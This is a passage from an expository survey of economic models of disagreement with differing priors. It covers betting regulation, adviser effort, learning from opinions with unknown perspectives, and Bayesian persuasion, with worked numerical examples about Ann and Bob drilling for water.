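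Duffie's practical objection matters more for research. Regulators would have to distinguish people who trade because their beliefs differ from people who trade to reduce a risk or because they have investigated the asset. A rule against betting could therefore also discourage investigation.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, asked whether any rule against betting could be consistent. They proposed three conditions:

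- The regulator allows any trade among people who share a belief.
- If it allows several separate trades of this kind, it allows them all together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

They proved that the only policy that meets all three is to allow every trade that everyone involved wants. Suppose Ann and Bob want to make the oil bet. Cai shares Ann's belief and will be rich if oil is expensive, while Djal shares Bob's belief and will be rich if it is cheap. If Ann insures Cai and Bob insures Djal, each deals only with someone who agrees, so the regulator must allow both trades, separately and together. Everyone would end up with the same money if Ann bet with Bob while Cai and Djal insured each other, so the regulator must allow that too. It must then also allow Ann and Bob's bet when Cai and Djal aren't there.

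The example exposes a flaw in the no-betting criterion: the four-person trade fails because no single belief favours both Ann and Bob, even though neither is trading with anyone who disagrees with them. But the last step of the argument is also open to question, because Ann takes over an existing risk while Cai is there, but she and Bob create a new one once he leaves. A regulator who cares about this difference can reject the condition on unrelated trades, at least in a market where it can see who is insuring whom.

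### When the adviser's effort pays

The belief-neutral criterion gives a different kind of answer for inquiry. Suppose again that Ann advises Bob on the pump, her prior mean is 2 and his is 0, and both see any signal she finds. With the costs used earlier, she finds a signal with probability 0.53, and her effort costs 0.59. A signal improves the decision by 0.5 by Bob's prior and by 3.5 by hers, so her effort is worth 0.26 by his prior, which is less than it costs, and 1.85 by hers, which is more.

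If a planner gives Ann's prior a weight of *h* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *h*, the effort pays when

*h* × 1.85 + (1 − *h*) × 0.26 ≥ 0.59

which requires *h* to be at least about 0.21. The criterion therefore cannot rank Ann's effort against no effort at all.

This calculation counts the loss from a bad pump once, which suits a firm that bears the loss as a whole. In Che and Kartik's model, Ann and Bob each bear the full loss, so a planner who adds their utilities counts it twice. The effort is then worthwhile even if Ann's prior has a weight of only about 0.02. The next table shows how much effort this planner would want.

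| Weight on Ann's prior | Value of a signal to the pair | Best probability of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.65 |

Under any reasonable belief, the best probability is from 0.29 to 0.65. Ann's choice of 0.53 is in this range and would be exactly right if her prior had a weight of 0.42.

A like-minded adviser, by contrast, clearly works too little. She ignores what Bob gains, so she finds a signal with probability 0.18, when 0.29 would be best for the pair. Disagreement makes up for this, and an adviser who differs from Bob by 0.82, or about eight metres, works exactly hard enough when judged by his prior.

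A test that only settles a bet improves no decision, so under every reasonable belief the right amount to spend on it is zero. When evidence helps Bob choose a pump, some spending is worthwhile under both priors, and Ann and Bob disagree about how much. Ann's effort also passes the no-betting criterion, because both of them want it and both would gain if they shared her prior.

All-or-nothing decisions can produce a sharper dispute. Suppose Bob decides whether to drill, he and Ann each get 1 if his decision is right, and a free survey is available that is accurate with probability 0.8. Bob's prior on water is 0.7 and Ann's is 0.95. Without the survey he will drill, and with it he will follow the result. Under his prior, the survey raises his chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.8, but under hers it lowers that chance from 0.95 to 0.8. Ann would pay to prevent the survey, and a planner who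 gave her prior a weight above 0.4 would agree with her.

### Traders who pay to learn

In a market, the same piece of information can both improve a decision and encourage a bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues modelled this with two traders with logarithmic utility. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that two situations are equally likely. In one, each will have 10 whatever happens. In the other, Ann will have 5 in state 1 and 15 in state 0, and Bob will have the reverse. They can trade a claim on the state, and Ann can pay to find out which situation they are in. Bob then learns it from how she trades.

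If both think the two states equally likely, they trade only to insure each other. Without the information, they have to compromise, insuring too much for one situation and too little for the other. The information helps both equally, but Ann pays for it, so she may decline to buy it even when it is worth the cost to the pair. Grossman and Stiglitz identified this problem, and Fischer Black suggested in 1986 that mistaken traders help solve it by making information more profitable.

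The example shows how far this solution works. Ann's and Bob's probabilities for state 1 always add up to 1, so the two probabilities move apart symmetrically.

| Ann's and Bob's probabilities for state 1 | Value of the information to Ann | Value to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.065 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.051 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

As their disagreement grows, Ann will pay more for the information but the pair gains less from it. Once she knows which situation they are in, she can remove her existing risk exactly, so she can bet more heavily against Bob. If the information costs 0.035, she won't buy it when they agree, although the pair would benefit. When their priors are 0.7 and 0.3, she buys it and it is worth the price. At 0.8 and 0.2, she still buys it, but most of the money is wasted. At 0.9 and 0.1, the information would lower their total expected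 utility even if it were free.

Because the example is symmetric, these totals are the same under every reasonable belief, so the belief-neutral criterion gives a clear answer whatever the research costs. The example also bears on the choice between subsidies and taxes that Pavan and colleagues describe. In this example, a subsidy for research can help traders who nearly agree, and a tax can help those who disagree strongly, so a regulator would need to know how much they disagree before choosing either.

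A buyer's choice of what to learn may also depend on what the seller will believe about it. In *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (2026), a buyer decides what to find out about a product's value to her, and the seller sets a price based on his own belief about the resulting demand. She doesn't know that belief, so she chooses the information that gives her the best guaranteed payoff across all the beliefs he might hold, given a limit on how far they can disagree. What she learns matters partly because it affects the price, and so how they divide the gains from trade.

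### Investors who choose what to believe

In the models so far, people have fixed beliefs and choose their evidence. In *Choosing to Disagree*, by Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2024), investors instead receive evidence for free and choose how informative they believe it is. They all start with the same prior and get equally good private signals about an asset. The price reflects everyone's signals, but imperfectly, because some people trade for unrelated reasons.

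Each investor enjoys looking forward to profits, a benefit economists call *anticipatory utility*. She chooses the beliefs that maximize this benefit minus her average loss from trading on distorted beliefs. If she chooses to believe that other investors know little, she learns less from the price and feels less certain about the asset, but she expects to make more money by trading against them.

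When prices are not very informative, the hope of profit leads all the investors to dismiss each other's signals and ignore the price. When prices are highly informative, the investors cannot all hold the same view, because an investor would do better to use the price if everyone else ignored it, but would lose little by ignoring it if everyone else used it. Identical people with the same prior therefore end up disagreeing about what the evidence means. In one numerical example, 98 per cent ignore the price and 2 per cent read it correctly.

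The model assumes that these beliefs are distorted, so it meets the condition that Brunnermeier and colleagues set for their criterion. A mere difference in priors between two people would not be enough to meet it.

Investors who can distort only their view of their own signals become overconfident in those signals. To an outsider, they might look like investors who had bought better information, since both trade aggressively on what they know. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a way to tell them apart, using Robert Verrecchia's 1982 model, in which investors buy more precise signals when they are more uncertain to begin with and when prices are noisier. Overconfidence is instead greater when investors are less uncertain to begin with and prices are less noisy, because exaggerating the quality of a signal does an investor less harm when she already knows a good deal from other sources.

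## Disagreement about what evidence means and whom to learn from, 2012 to 2016

When Ann pays for a test to change Bob's mind, she expects him to interpret the result as she does, and they know each other's priors. Real colleagues often lack both advantages. Bob may think the test is less reliable than Ann does. If he hears only her conclusion, he may not know how much of it comes from evidence and how much from her prior. Yildiz studied disagreement about how to interpret evidence with Daron Acemoglu and Victor Chernozhukov, and the problem of unknown priors with Rajiv Sethi.

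### When more data drives people apart again

Ann and Bob eventually agree if they see the same surveys and both know how accurate the surveys are, because the long-run share of "water" results then reveals the state. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, found that this argument can fail if people are even slightly unsure of the surveys' accuracy.

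Suppose Ann's prior on water is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann is 99 per cent sure that the accuracy is within half a percentage point of 80 per cent, and Bob is 99 per cent sure that it is within half a point of 78 per cent. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to a case in which every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. In that case they can learn nothing about the field from the share of "water" results, because every share is as likely with water as without it.

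The table gives their beliefs if exactly 80 per cent of the results are "water", however many surveys they see.

| Surveys seen | Ann's probability of water | Bob's probability of water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

After 20 surveys, nobody could tell an accuracy of 78 per cent from one of 80 per cent, and 16 "water" results are strong evidence of water whichever accuracy is right. After 100,000 surveys with the same 80 per cent share of "water" results, Ann is certain there is water, because that is exactly the share she expected if there was. Bob expected 78 per cent if there was water and 22 per cent if there was none, and chance can no longer explain a share of 80 per cent. He decides that he was wrong about the surveys and returns to his prior.

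Both can foresee this. Ann is 99 per cent sure that she will learn the truth and that Bob will end up back at 1/3, while Bob is equally sure that he will learn the truth and she will not. Under either prior, the expected gap between them rises from 0.33 before the surveys to 0.56 after infinitely many.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In any model where people are certain how signals relate to the state, one can add an arbitrarily small amount of doubt that leaves each person almost certain of learning the truth, yet almost certain that their beliefs will stay a substantial distance apart. They also proved that if the doubt is small enough, beliefs will first come close together and stay close for a long time. People who act after a moderate amount of evidence may therefore behave much as if they had a common prior.

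Bob returns to his prior, going from near certainty to doubt, even though the share of "water" results stays the same. People do sometimes lose faith in evidence because there is too much of it. For example, if inspectors found nuclear residue at three sites in a country, we would suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they found it everywhere they looked, we would suspect their instruments.

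### How people react to surprises

The theorem guarantees that some small doubts keep people from agreeing, but others do not. Whether a doubt has this effect depends largely on the *tails* of a person's beliefs about accuracy, meaning the probabilities he gives to values far from the one he expects.

Suppose Ann and Bob both start out thinking water is as likely to be present as not, but Ann expects the surveys to be 90 per cent accurate and Bob expects 60 per cent. In the long run, 90 per cent of the results are "water". Bob expected 60 per cent if there was water and 40 per cent if there was none, so the figure is 30 points higher than he expected in the first case and 50 points higher in the second. Either gap would surprise him, so his conclusion depends on how much more surprising he finds the larger one.

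- If his beliefs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors are 6 and 10 standard deviations. The smaller error is about 80 trillion times as likely as the larger, so he becomes certain that there is water. A normal distribution has *thin* tails.
- If the probability falls only with the square of the distance, the smaller error is (50 ÷ 30)², or 2.8, times as likely. Bob's probability of water then stops at 0.74. It would stop there even if he had started out much surer of his 60 per cent, because shrinking his doubts in proportion leaves this ratio unchanged. Such a distribution has *fat* tails.

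Fat tails are a fairly ordinary assumption, since a person has fat-tailed beliefs if he thinks his errors are normally distributed but is unsure how large they tend to be.

Even with fat tails of this kind, the disagreement is small if people expect nearly the same accuracy. If Ann expected 80 per cent and Bob 78, a long-run share of 80 per cent would move Bob from an even prior to a belief of 0.999. The earlier example produced a large disagreement from a two-point difference only because Bob's confidence dropped abruptly outside a narrow range. When beliefs are smoother, people must differ a good deal about how accurate the evidence is for their lasting disagreement to matter in practice.

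### Less reason to persuade, more reason to wait

Someone who expects others to read her evidence differently has less to gain from producing it. Suppose Bob alone decides whether to drill, and Ann gets 1 if he decides correctly. With the beliefs in the first example, she expects 0.33 without any surveys, because Bob won't drill. Twenty surveys would almost always lead him to the right decision, so they are worth about 0.66 to her. A series of 100,000 is worth almost nothing to her because she expects him to dismiss it, so she would stop early if she could.

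Milder disagreements about what evidence means also matter. In Che and Kartik's model of an adviser, suppose the evidence is public, Ann's prior mean is 2 and Bob's is 0. Ann thinks the noise in her signal has a variance of 1. Bob may think the variance is larger, and so give the signal less weight, or smaller, and so give it more. With the same costs of effort as before, Ann responds as follows.

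| Noise variance, according to Bob | Weight he gives the signal | Value of a signal to Ann | Probability that she finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.16 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

Bob's distrust of the signal weakens her motive to persuade him, so she puts in less effort. If he instead trusts the signal more than she does, she works slightly harder, because he will move further towards her view.

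A trader may benefit when the other side fails to learn. Suppose Bob owns a claim that pays 1 if there is water, and Ann wants to buy it and can name the price. Bob again puts the probability of water at 1/3, and Ann puts it at 2/3. If she buys now, she pays 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. If both knew how accurate the surveys were, they would agree once the results were in, so she would gain nothing by waiting and would buy at once. With the doubts in the first example, she expects a long series of surveys to tell her the truth and leave Bob at 1/3. She would then buy, still at 1/3, only if there is water. Her expected gain from this is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, so she waits. Yildiz's bargainers also waited for evidence, but because each expected it to persuade the other.

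In the 2006 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found that partners with common interests may prefer to act before more information about their payoffs arrives. Partners who now agree on a plan could disagree after seeing new evidence if they interpret it differently.

### Opinions without reasons

So far Bob has seen the evidence itself. Often, though, he hears only an opinion, which combines evidence with the speaker's prior. If he knows that prior, he can subtract it and recover the evidence. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, studied the case where he doesn't know it.

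One of their examples is the murder trial of the American football star O. J. Simpson. In a survey during jury selection, 54 per cent of white respondents and 10 per cent of black respondents thought Simpson guilty or probably guilty. By the end of the closing arguments, the figures were 70 and 12 per cent. After the verdict, when everybody had seen how sharply opinion was divided, they were 63 and 15 per cent, so the gap had narrowed only from 58 to 48 percentage points. The survey alone cannot explain why the gap stayed so wide, since the two groups may have followed different news coverage or judged the police differently.

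In the model, people announce their best guesses truthfully, revise them after hearing the others, and continue until nobody has anything to add. Suppose Ann and Bob are estimating the depth of water in units of ten metres, and every variance is 1. Each person's first guess is halfway between their prior mean and their private signal. Bob believes that geologists with Ann's training have, on average, a prior mean of 40 metres. Ann believes that the average for those with Bob's training is 60. In fact, both have a prior mean of 50 and receive a signal of 50, so both announce 50.

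Ann reasons that if Bob started from 60 and arrived at 50, his signal was probably 40. She can't be sure of his prior, so she gives this inference a weight of only 0.2 and moves to 48. Bob infers that Ann's signal was probably 60 and moves to 52. They had the same prior and evidence, so their disagreement comes only from having talked.

More talk doesn't help, because Ann could have predicted Bob's 52 from the first two announcements and learns nothing from hearing it. If people's priors are independent of each other, they communicate no evidence after the first round, and some of their evidence stays private.

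The loss is greatest in large groups. Suppose a group's combined evidence has a noise variance of 1, however many people share it, and two members have backgrounds that lead to different priors on average. If everyone knew each other's priors, talking would halve the expected gap between these two. If priors are hidden, 60 per cent of the gap remains in a group of two, 85 per cent in a group of ten and 98 per cent in a group of a hundred. In the large group, each person has so little evidence that their announcement reveals hardly anything except their prior.

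The conclusion changes if priors are even slightly correlated. Ann can then infer something about Bob's prior from her own, which affects how she reacts to his first announcement. Bob can work out from her reaction what she expected of him, and from that her prior and her signal. Sethi and Yildiz proved that in nearly all such cases two rounds of announcements reveal all private information. They did not expect real people to manage this, because everybody would have to know the exact correlations and trust everybody else to make equally subtle inferences. People who cannot do this will behave much as if their priors were independent.

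The same paper considers a society of two groups whose members know the priors of their own group but not those of the other. Suppose a fifth of a large population belongs to the minority, the combined evidence again has a variance of 1, both groups start with an average guess of 40 metres and the true depth is 70. After the first announcements, the minority's average guess is 45 metres and the majority's is 53. The majority gets closer only because its members can interpret more of the opinions they hear. Another round of announcements would close the gap if everyone could draw the necessary inferences, but until then an onlooker might wrongly conclude that the minority reasons badly.

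### The well informed and the well understood

If Bob can consult only one person, he has to consider both what that person knows and how well he can interpret their opinion. Sethi and Yildiz (2016) modelled this choice in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*. They call a person's prior mean her *perspective*.

Suppose each source has a prior variance of 1 and receives a signal equal to the truth plus noise with variance *s*. Bob's uncertainty about the source's perspective has variance *v*. The trade-off follows in three steps.

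1. By Bayes' rule, the source gives her signal a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *s*) and her perspective a weight of *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). Her opinion is therefore (signal + *s* × perspective) ÷ (1 + *s*).
2. Bob multiplies the opinion by 1 + *s*, which gives him signal + *s* × perspective. He then subtracts *s* times the perspective he expects her to have.
3. What remains is the truth plus two errors. The noise in her signal has variance *s*. His mistake about her perspective, multiplied by *s*, has variance *s*²*v*.

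effective noise = *s* + *s*²*v*

Bob chooses the source with the lowest effective noise. Suppose Ann's signal has a variance of 1, but Bob hardly knows her, so *v* is 2. Her effective noise is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. His old colleague Cai has a noisier signal, with a variance of 1.5, but Bob knows his perspective well, so *v* is 0.2. Cai's effective noise is 1.5 + 2.25 × 0.2 = 1.95, so Bob consults Cai even though Ann is better informed.

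The second term contains *s*² because a poorly informed source relies more on her prior, so Bob needs to know that prior more precisely. If Ann were an expert with a signal variance of 0.5, her score would be 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and Bob would consult her despite knowing little about her. He would choose her over Cai only if her signal variance were below about 0.77, roughly half of Cai's.

Bob can correct for any bias he knows, so his choice of source does not depend on how far the source's perspective is from his own. Similarly, a reader of election polls may learn more from a pollster with a known bias than from one with a larger sample but an unknown bias.

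Sethi and Yildiz take each person's evidence as given, but the formula also bears on how hard an adviser will work to find evidence. Suppose the adviser in Che and Kartik's model has a prior mean of 2 and can only state an opinion. If Bob knows her prior, her opinion is as good as her evidence, and finding a signal is worth 3.5 to her. If his best guess of her prior is right but he is unsure of it, with *v* equal to 2, he gives half as much weight to what he infers from her opinion. The signal is then worth 2.1 to her, and the probability that she finds one falls from 0.53 to 0.43. An adviser whose prior others are unsure of therefore has good reason to produce evidence that they can check for themselves.

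Uncertainty about priors also affects what evidence a persuader chooses to produce. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studied a persuader who designs a test without knowing the other side's prior and prepares for the worst case. She found that not knowing the prior leads the persuader to hedge.

### How people come to listen only to each other

Each time Bob hears an opinion, he also learns something about the perspective behind it. Suppose his own signal has a variance of 1. Consulting Cai once reduces Bob's uncertainty about Cai's perspective from 0.2 to 0.16 and improves Cai's score from 1.95 to 1.87. Consulting Ann instead would have reduced his uncertainty about her perspective from 2 to 0.86 and improved her score from 3 to 1.86. She would then have been the better source, and her advantage would have grown with further consultations. But Bob chooses the best source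 for the current question, so he keeps consulting Cai and never learns more about Ann's perspective.

In the full model, the topic and each person's expertise change every period. Bob permanently stops listening to someone when, even at her best informed, she is less useful to him than a familiar source at his worst informed. Suppose signal variances range from 0.5 to 1. A perfectly understood source then never scores worse than 1, and a stranger's best score is 0.5 + 0.25*v*. The long-run outcome depends on how uncertain people initially are about each other's perspectives.

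- If *v* is below 2, a well-informed stranger can always win Bob's attention. Everybody eventually gets to know everybody else and listens to whoever knows most about the topic.
- If *v* is above about 14.5, everyone stays for ever with the first person they consult.
- If *v* is between 4 and about 14.5, the population can split into separate groups whose members listen only to each other. Sethi and Yildiz proved that any division into groups of at least two people can arise.

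The split can occur even if everybody starts out alike, because people who know more about a topic learn more about a speaker's perspective from her opinion on it. They can guess her evidence better, and so judge more accurately how much of her opinion comes from her perspective. Suppose half the population knows the first topic well. Everybody consults the leading expert, but only the well-informed half come to understand her perspective. If the other half know the next topic better, they consult a new expert, while the first half stay with the one they understand. A few more rounds can make the division permanent.

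The proof shows only that such divisions are possible. Small circles of trusted sources are much more likely. Sethi and Yildiz simulated populations in which *v* starts at 3.3 and each person is well informed on half of all topics. People kept listening to everyone else 82 per cent of the time in groups of three, but only 32 per cent of the time in groups of five. In groups of fifteen, about nine in ten people ended up with three to five sources. The number of sources hardly grows with the population, because Bob turns to a stranger only when all his familiar sources are poorly informed, and each new familiar source makes that less likely. People who plan ahead sometimes consult a stranger to make that person a more useful source later, but they also settle on a small set.

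The same process can bias the choice of experts. In one example, two journal editors from different fields handle the same sequence of papers. At first, each editor sends every paper to a referee in the paper's field. But an editor learns more about a referee's perspective when the paper is in the editor's own field, and may come to understand one referee so well that he sends her every paper. Sethi and Yildiz found that editors tend to favour referees from their own fields, even for papers outside those fields. Referees from larger fields also receive more than their share of papers they know little about, because editors have had more chances to learn their perspectives.

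Sethi and Yildiz (2016) explain in *Supplement to "Communication with Unknown Perspectives"* that learning the truth afterwards strengthens these attachments. If Bob later discovers the true depth, he can look back at Cai's opinion and judge Cai's perspective more precisely, but he learns nothing about Ann, whom he did not consult. However, if everyone learns the truth immediately, people who have consulted the same sources understand those sources equally well, so separate groups are less likely to form.

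A stronger remedy is for people to revise their perspectives as they see how past questions turned out. All perspectives then converge on the same long-run average, and everybody eventually listens to the best-informed person. This can take a long time if people hold their initial views firmly, and early on it makes them rely even more on familiar sources. Convergence requires people to see the true answers, or at least to know exactly how their evidence relates to those answers. If they are unsure of that relationship, their perspectives may never converge.

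## Choosing tests and trials to change a sceptic's mind, 2016 to 2025

In most of the models so far, Ann could work harder to find a signal but could not choose what kind to look for. Real persuaders often have that choice. A drug company decides which animal tests to run before a regulator rules on human trials, and a minister decides where to pilot a policy and what to measure. If the audience starts from a different prior, the most persuasive test may leave part of the question open, and the person in charge may expect the most persuasive trial to fail.

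### A test chosen in public

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, studied a *sender* who designs an experiment and a *receiver* who sees the result and acts. The sender has no private information and chooses the experiment openly, so the receiver has no reason to suspect her of hiding anything. Both know that their priors differ, and neither rules out any state. As in the no-trade theorem, they agree on how likely each result is in each state. The sender can choose any experiment at no cost, so the model gives an upper limit on what a real persuader could gain.

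Let Ann be the sender and Bob the receiver. Because they agree about how the experiment works, a result changes their odds by the same factor, and the ratio between her odds and his never changes. We can therefore work out her posterior from his without knowing what the experiment was:

Ann's posterior for a state = Bob's posterior × (Ann's prior ÷ Bob's prior) ÷ *K*

Here *K* is the sum of Bob's posterior × (Ann's prior ÷ Bob's prior) over all the states, which makes Ann's posterior probabilities add up to 1. It also equals Ann's prior probability of the result divided by Bob's. Suppose Ann's prior on water is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, so the ratio of their priors is 4 for water and 1/4 for no water. If a result moves Bob's probability of water to 0.5, *K* is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 2.125, which means Ann thought that result about twice as likely as Bob did. Her posterior on water is 2 ÷ 2.125,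 or 0.94.

Disagreement therefore gives Ann no new ways to move Bob's beliefs, since she could bring about the same sets of posteriors in him if they shared a prior. Disagreement only changes how likely she thinks each posterior is.

### The optimistic and the pessimistic sender

Suppose Ann is a driller whose fee is proportional to what Bob invests in a well, and Bob invests an amount equal to the probability he assigns to finding water. Ann wants that probability to be as high as possible, whether or not there is any water.

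If Ann and Bob have a common prior, no experiment helps her, because they agree about how likely each result is and Bob's posterior will on average equal his prior (the martingale property). If her prior is instead 0.8 and his is 0.2, she thinks a perfect test has an 80 per cent chance of raising his investment to 1, so she expects it to rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If we swap the priors, she expects the same test to reduce his investment from 0.8 to 0.2, so she prefers no test.

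Kartik, Lee and Suen's *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* implies that a weaker test has a smaller effect in the same direction. With the survey, which has an accuracy of 0.8, the optimistic Ann expects investment of 0.36 instead of 0.2, and the pessimistic Ann expects 0.64 instead of 0.8.

To see why no cleverer test would help the pessimist, we can write Bob's investment as a function of Ann's own posterior, *q*. Her odds are always 16 times his if she is the optimist, and his are always 16 times hers if she is the pessimist. This gives

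investment when Ann is the optimist = *q* ÷ (16 − 15*q*)

investment when Ann is the pessimist = 16*q* ÷ (1 + 15*q*)

| Ann's posterior | Bob's investment if Ann started at 0.8 and he started at 0.2 | Bob's investment if Ann started at 0.2 and he started at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
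| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An experiment spreads out Ann's posterior while keeping its average at her prior. The optimist's curve gets steeper as it rises, so she gains more from good news than she loses from equally large bad news. Good news from the survey moves her from 0.8 to 0.94 and raises Bob's investment from 0.20 to 0.50, while bad news moves her to 0.5 and lowers his investment to 0.06. The pessimist's curve flattens as it rises. In that case Bob is already investing 0.80, so good news can raise his investment only a little, while bad news can lower it a lot.

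In general, Ann gains from some experiment exactly when her payoff curve rises somewhere above the straight line that touches it at her prior. (With more than two states, the line becomes a plane.) Her highest possible expected payoff is the height at her prior of the lowest cap that covers the curve and never bends upwards. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow developed this method in 2011 for people with a common prior, and Alonso and Câmara used the conversion formula to extend it to people who disagree. The optimist's cap is the straight line from 0 to 1, which has a height of 0.8 at her prior, so she can't do better than a perfect test. The pessimist's curve is its own cap, so she can't do better than no test.

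When Ann's payoff rises one for one with Bob's action, her gain is simpler to calculate. Bob expects his action to stay the same on average, so any gain she expects must come from their disagreement about which result will occur. Her expected gain is the sum, over all results, of her probability minus his, multiplied by the action he would then take. From a perfect test, the optimist expects to gain (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0 = 0.6, and the pessimist expects to lose 0.6. Ann therefore wants an experiment whose favourable results she thinks are more likely than Bob does.

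### Persuading someone who already believes

The pessimistic driller thinks Bob is wrong but profits from his mistake, so she does not want to correct it. With only two states, she should run no test. Alonso and Câmara found that with three or more states, a sender in her position can nearly always find a test that she expects will make the receiver's belief even more favourable to her.

In the main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects the project to bring to his agency. The politician and the bureaucrat have the following priors.

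| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, while the politician expects only 1.1. She therefore expects that a test revealing the exact benefit would reduce his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average. Her best experiment reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the benefit must be 1 or 2, and his effort rises to 1.83 because he thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1. She gives this second result a probability of 0.9, while he gives it 0.6, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

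The politician thinks the benefit is 1, so she is confident that it is not 1.5. She expects the bureaucrat to learn something true from the test but draw what she regards as the wrong conclusion. After the result she expects, her estimate would be 1.06 and his 1.83, widening the gap from 0.6 to 0.78. Partners in a joint project who paid for a public test expected it to bring their views closer together, but the politician does not share the bureaucrat's goals and designs her test so that it will probably increase their disagreement.

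Alonso and Câmara also described the exceptions, in which no experiment can help the sender. These occur when the ratio of the politician's prior to the bureaucrat's in each state, plotted against the benefit, forms a straight line that slopes downwards. With only two states, the points always lie on a straight line, which is why the pessimistic driller could do nothing. With three or more states they rarely do, so a sender can gain for almost every pair of priors.

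But the gain may be too small to matter. Suppose the bureaucrat thinks the three benefits equally likely, and the politician gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The ratios are then 1.5, 1.05 and 0.45, which lie almost on a line. The best test with two possible results would raise the effort she expects by only about 0.0003, from a base of 1.5, which is less than almost any cost of running the test. Even in the first example, where the two disagree about nearly everything, she expects a gain of only 6 per cent.

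A sender can nearly always gain by designing a test, even if she wants the receiver to fail. Suppose an established firm wants a new competitor to misjudge the market. The established firm expects the competitor's loss to be the squared difference between the two firms' best guesses, plus the variance of the established firm's belief. Any informative test reduces the variance on average. With a common prior, the two best guesses are always equal, so the test can only help the competitor. If the priors differ and there are at least three states, the established firm can nearly always design a test that increases the squared difference by more than it reduces the variance.

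These results may explain a puzzle about lobbying. Kamenica and Gentzkow considered a lobbyist who commissions a study to influence a well-meaning politician. If the two share a prior, the lobbyist should pay either for a study that reveals everything or for no study. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Alonso and Câmara showed that if the two have different priors, the lobbyist often does best with a study that reveals only part of the truth, and expects more favourable results from it than the politician does.

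But a partial study doesn't prove that priors differ. Alonso and Câmara showed that a sender with a different prior chooses the same experiment as one who shares the receiver's prior but has different stakes, with her payoff in each state multiplied by the ratio of the priors. An onlooker therefore cannot tell from the choice of experiment whether the sender has different beliefs or different stakes, as with Ann's choice between simple tests. Industries may also decline to publish studies they dislike.

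The paper's example of a strategically incomplete trial has a similar weakness. Some American police departments tested body-worn cameras and let every officer in the trial watch the video before writing a report. Critics thought this would affect what officers wrote. The designers could have measured the effect at no extra cost by making some officers write first, but didn't. They may have feared the answer, as Alonso and Câmara suggest, or thought the question unimportant.

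### Letting a policy fail

Often nobody can design a test so precisely, and the only way to learn about a policy is to try it. The evidence then depends on how hard people work to make the policy succeed. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch, 2016) studied a principal who chooses a policy and an agent who carries it out. The two share the same goals but disagree about which policy will achieve them.

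As in Van den Steen's model of managers, an agent who doubts a policy puts less effort into it. His low effort makes the outcome less informative, because a failure could be due to either the policy or the way he carried it out. Hirsch found that the principal often lets the agent follow the policy he prefers for this reason. The agent then works harder, both of them learn more from the outcome, and they are more likely to agree afterwards. Sometimes she does this even though she is sure his policy is wrong, so that its failure will convince him.

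An example simpler than Hirsch's model shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose either policy X or policy Y is right, and the agent carries out one policy this year and one next year. The right policy succeeds with a probability equal to the agent's effort, and the wrong one always fails. Success is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent, and effort lowers the agent's payoff by half its square. If he considers only the current year, his best effort equals the probability he gives to that year's policy being right. The principal is certain that X is right, while the agent gives Y a probability of 0.8.

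- If she imposes X in both years, he makes an effort of only 0.2 in the first. She gives X a 20 per cent chance of success, which would prove to him that X is right and lead him to make a full effort in the second year. If X fails, his probability for X drops slightly, from 0.2 to 0.17. Averaging over the two cases, she puts the chance of success in the second year at 0.33.
- If she lets him try Y first, he makes an effort of 0.8, and she knows he will fail. Because he tried so hard, the failure lowers his probability for Y from 0.8 to 0.44. She then imposes X, and he makes an effort of 0.56, which is also the chance of success.

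Giving way lowers her chance of success by 0.20 in the first year and raises it by 0.22 in the second. She is already certain, so she learns nothing from the trial, and its only value to her is in persuading the agent. The next table shows how her choice depends on the agent's prior.

| Agent's prior on Y | Second-year chance of success if X comes first | Second-year chance of success if Y comes first | Importance of the second year, relative to the first, above which she lets him try Y |
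|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | she never does |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.3 |

In this example she gives way only if the agent actually favours the wrong policy and the future matters enough. The more strongly he favours Y, the less she loses by postponing X, because he would have put little effort into making X work. They must also be able to tell whether a policy has succeeded. If they could observe the outcome only half the time, each number in the last column would double.

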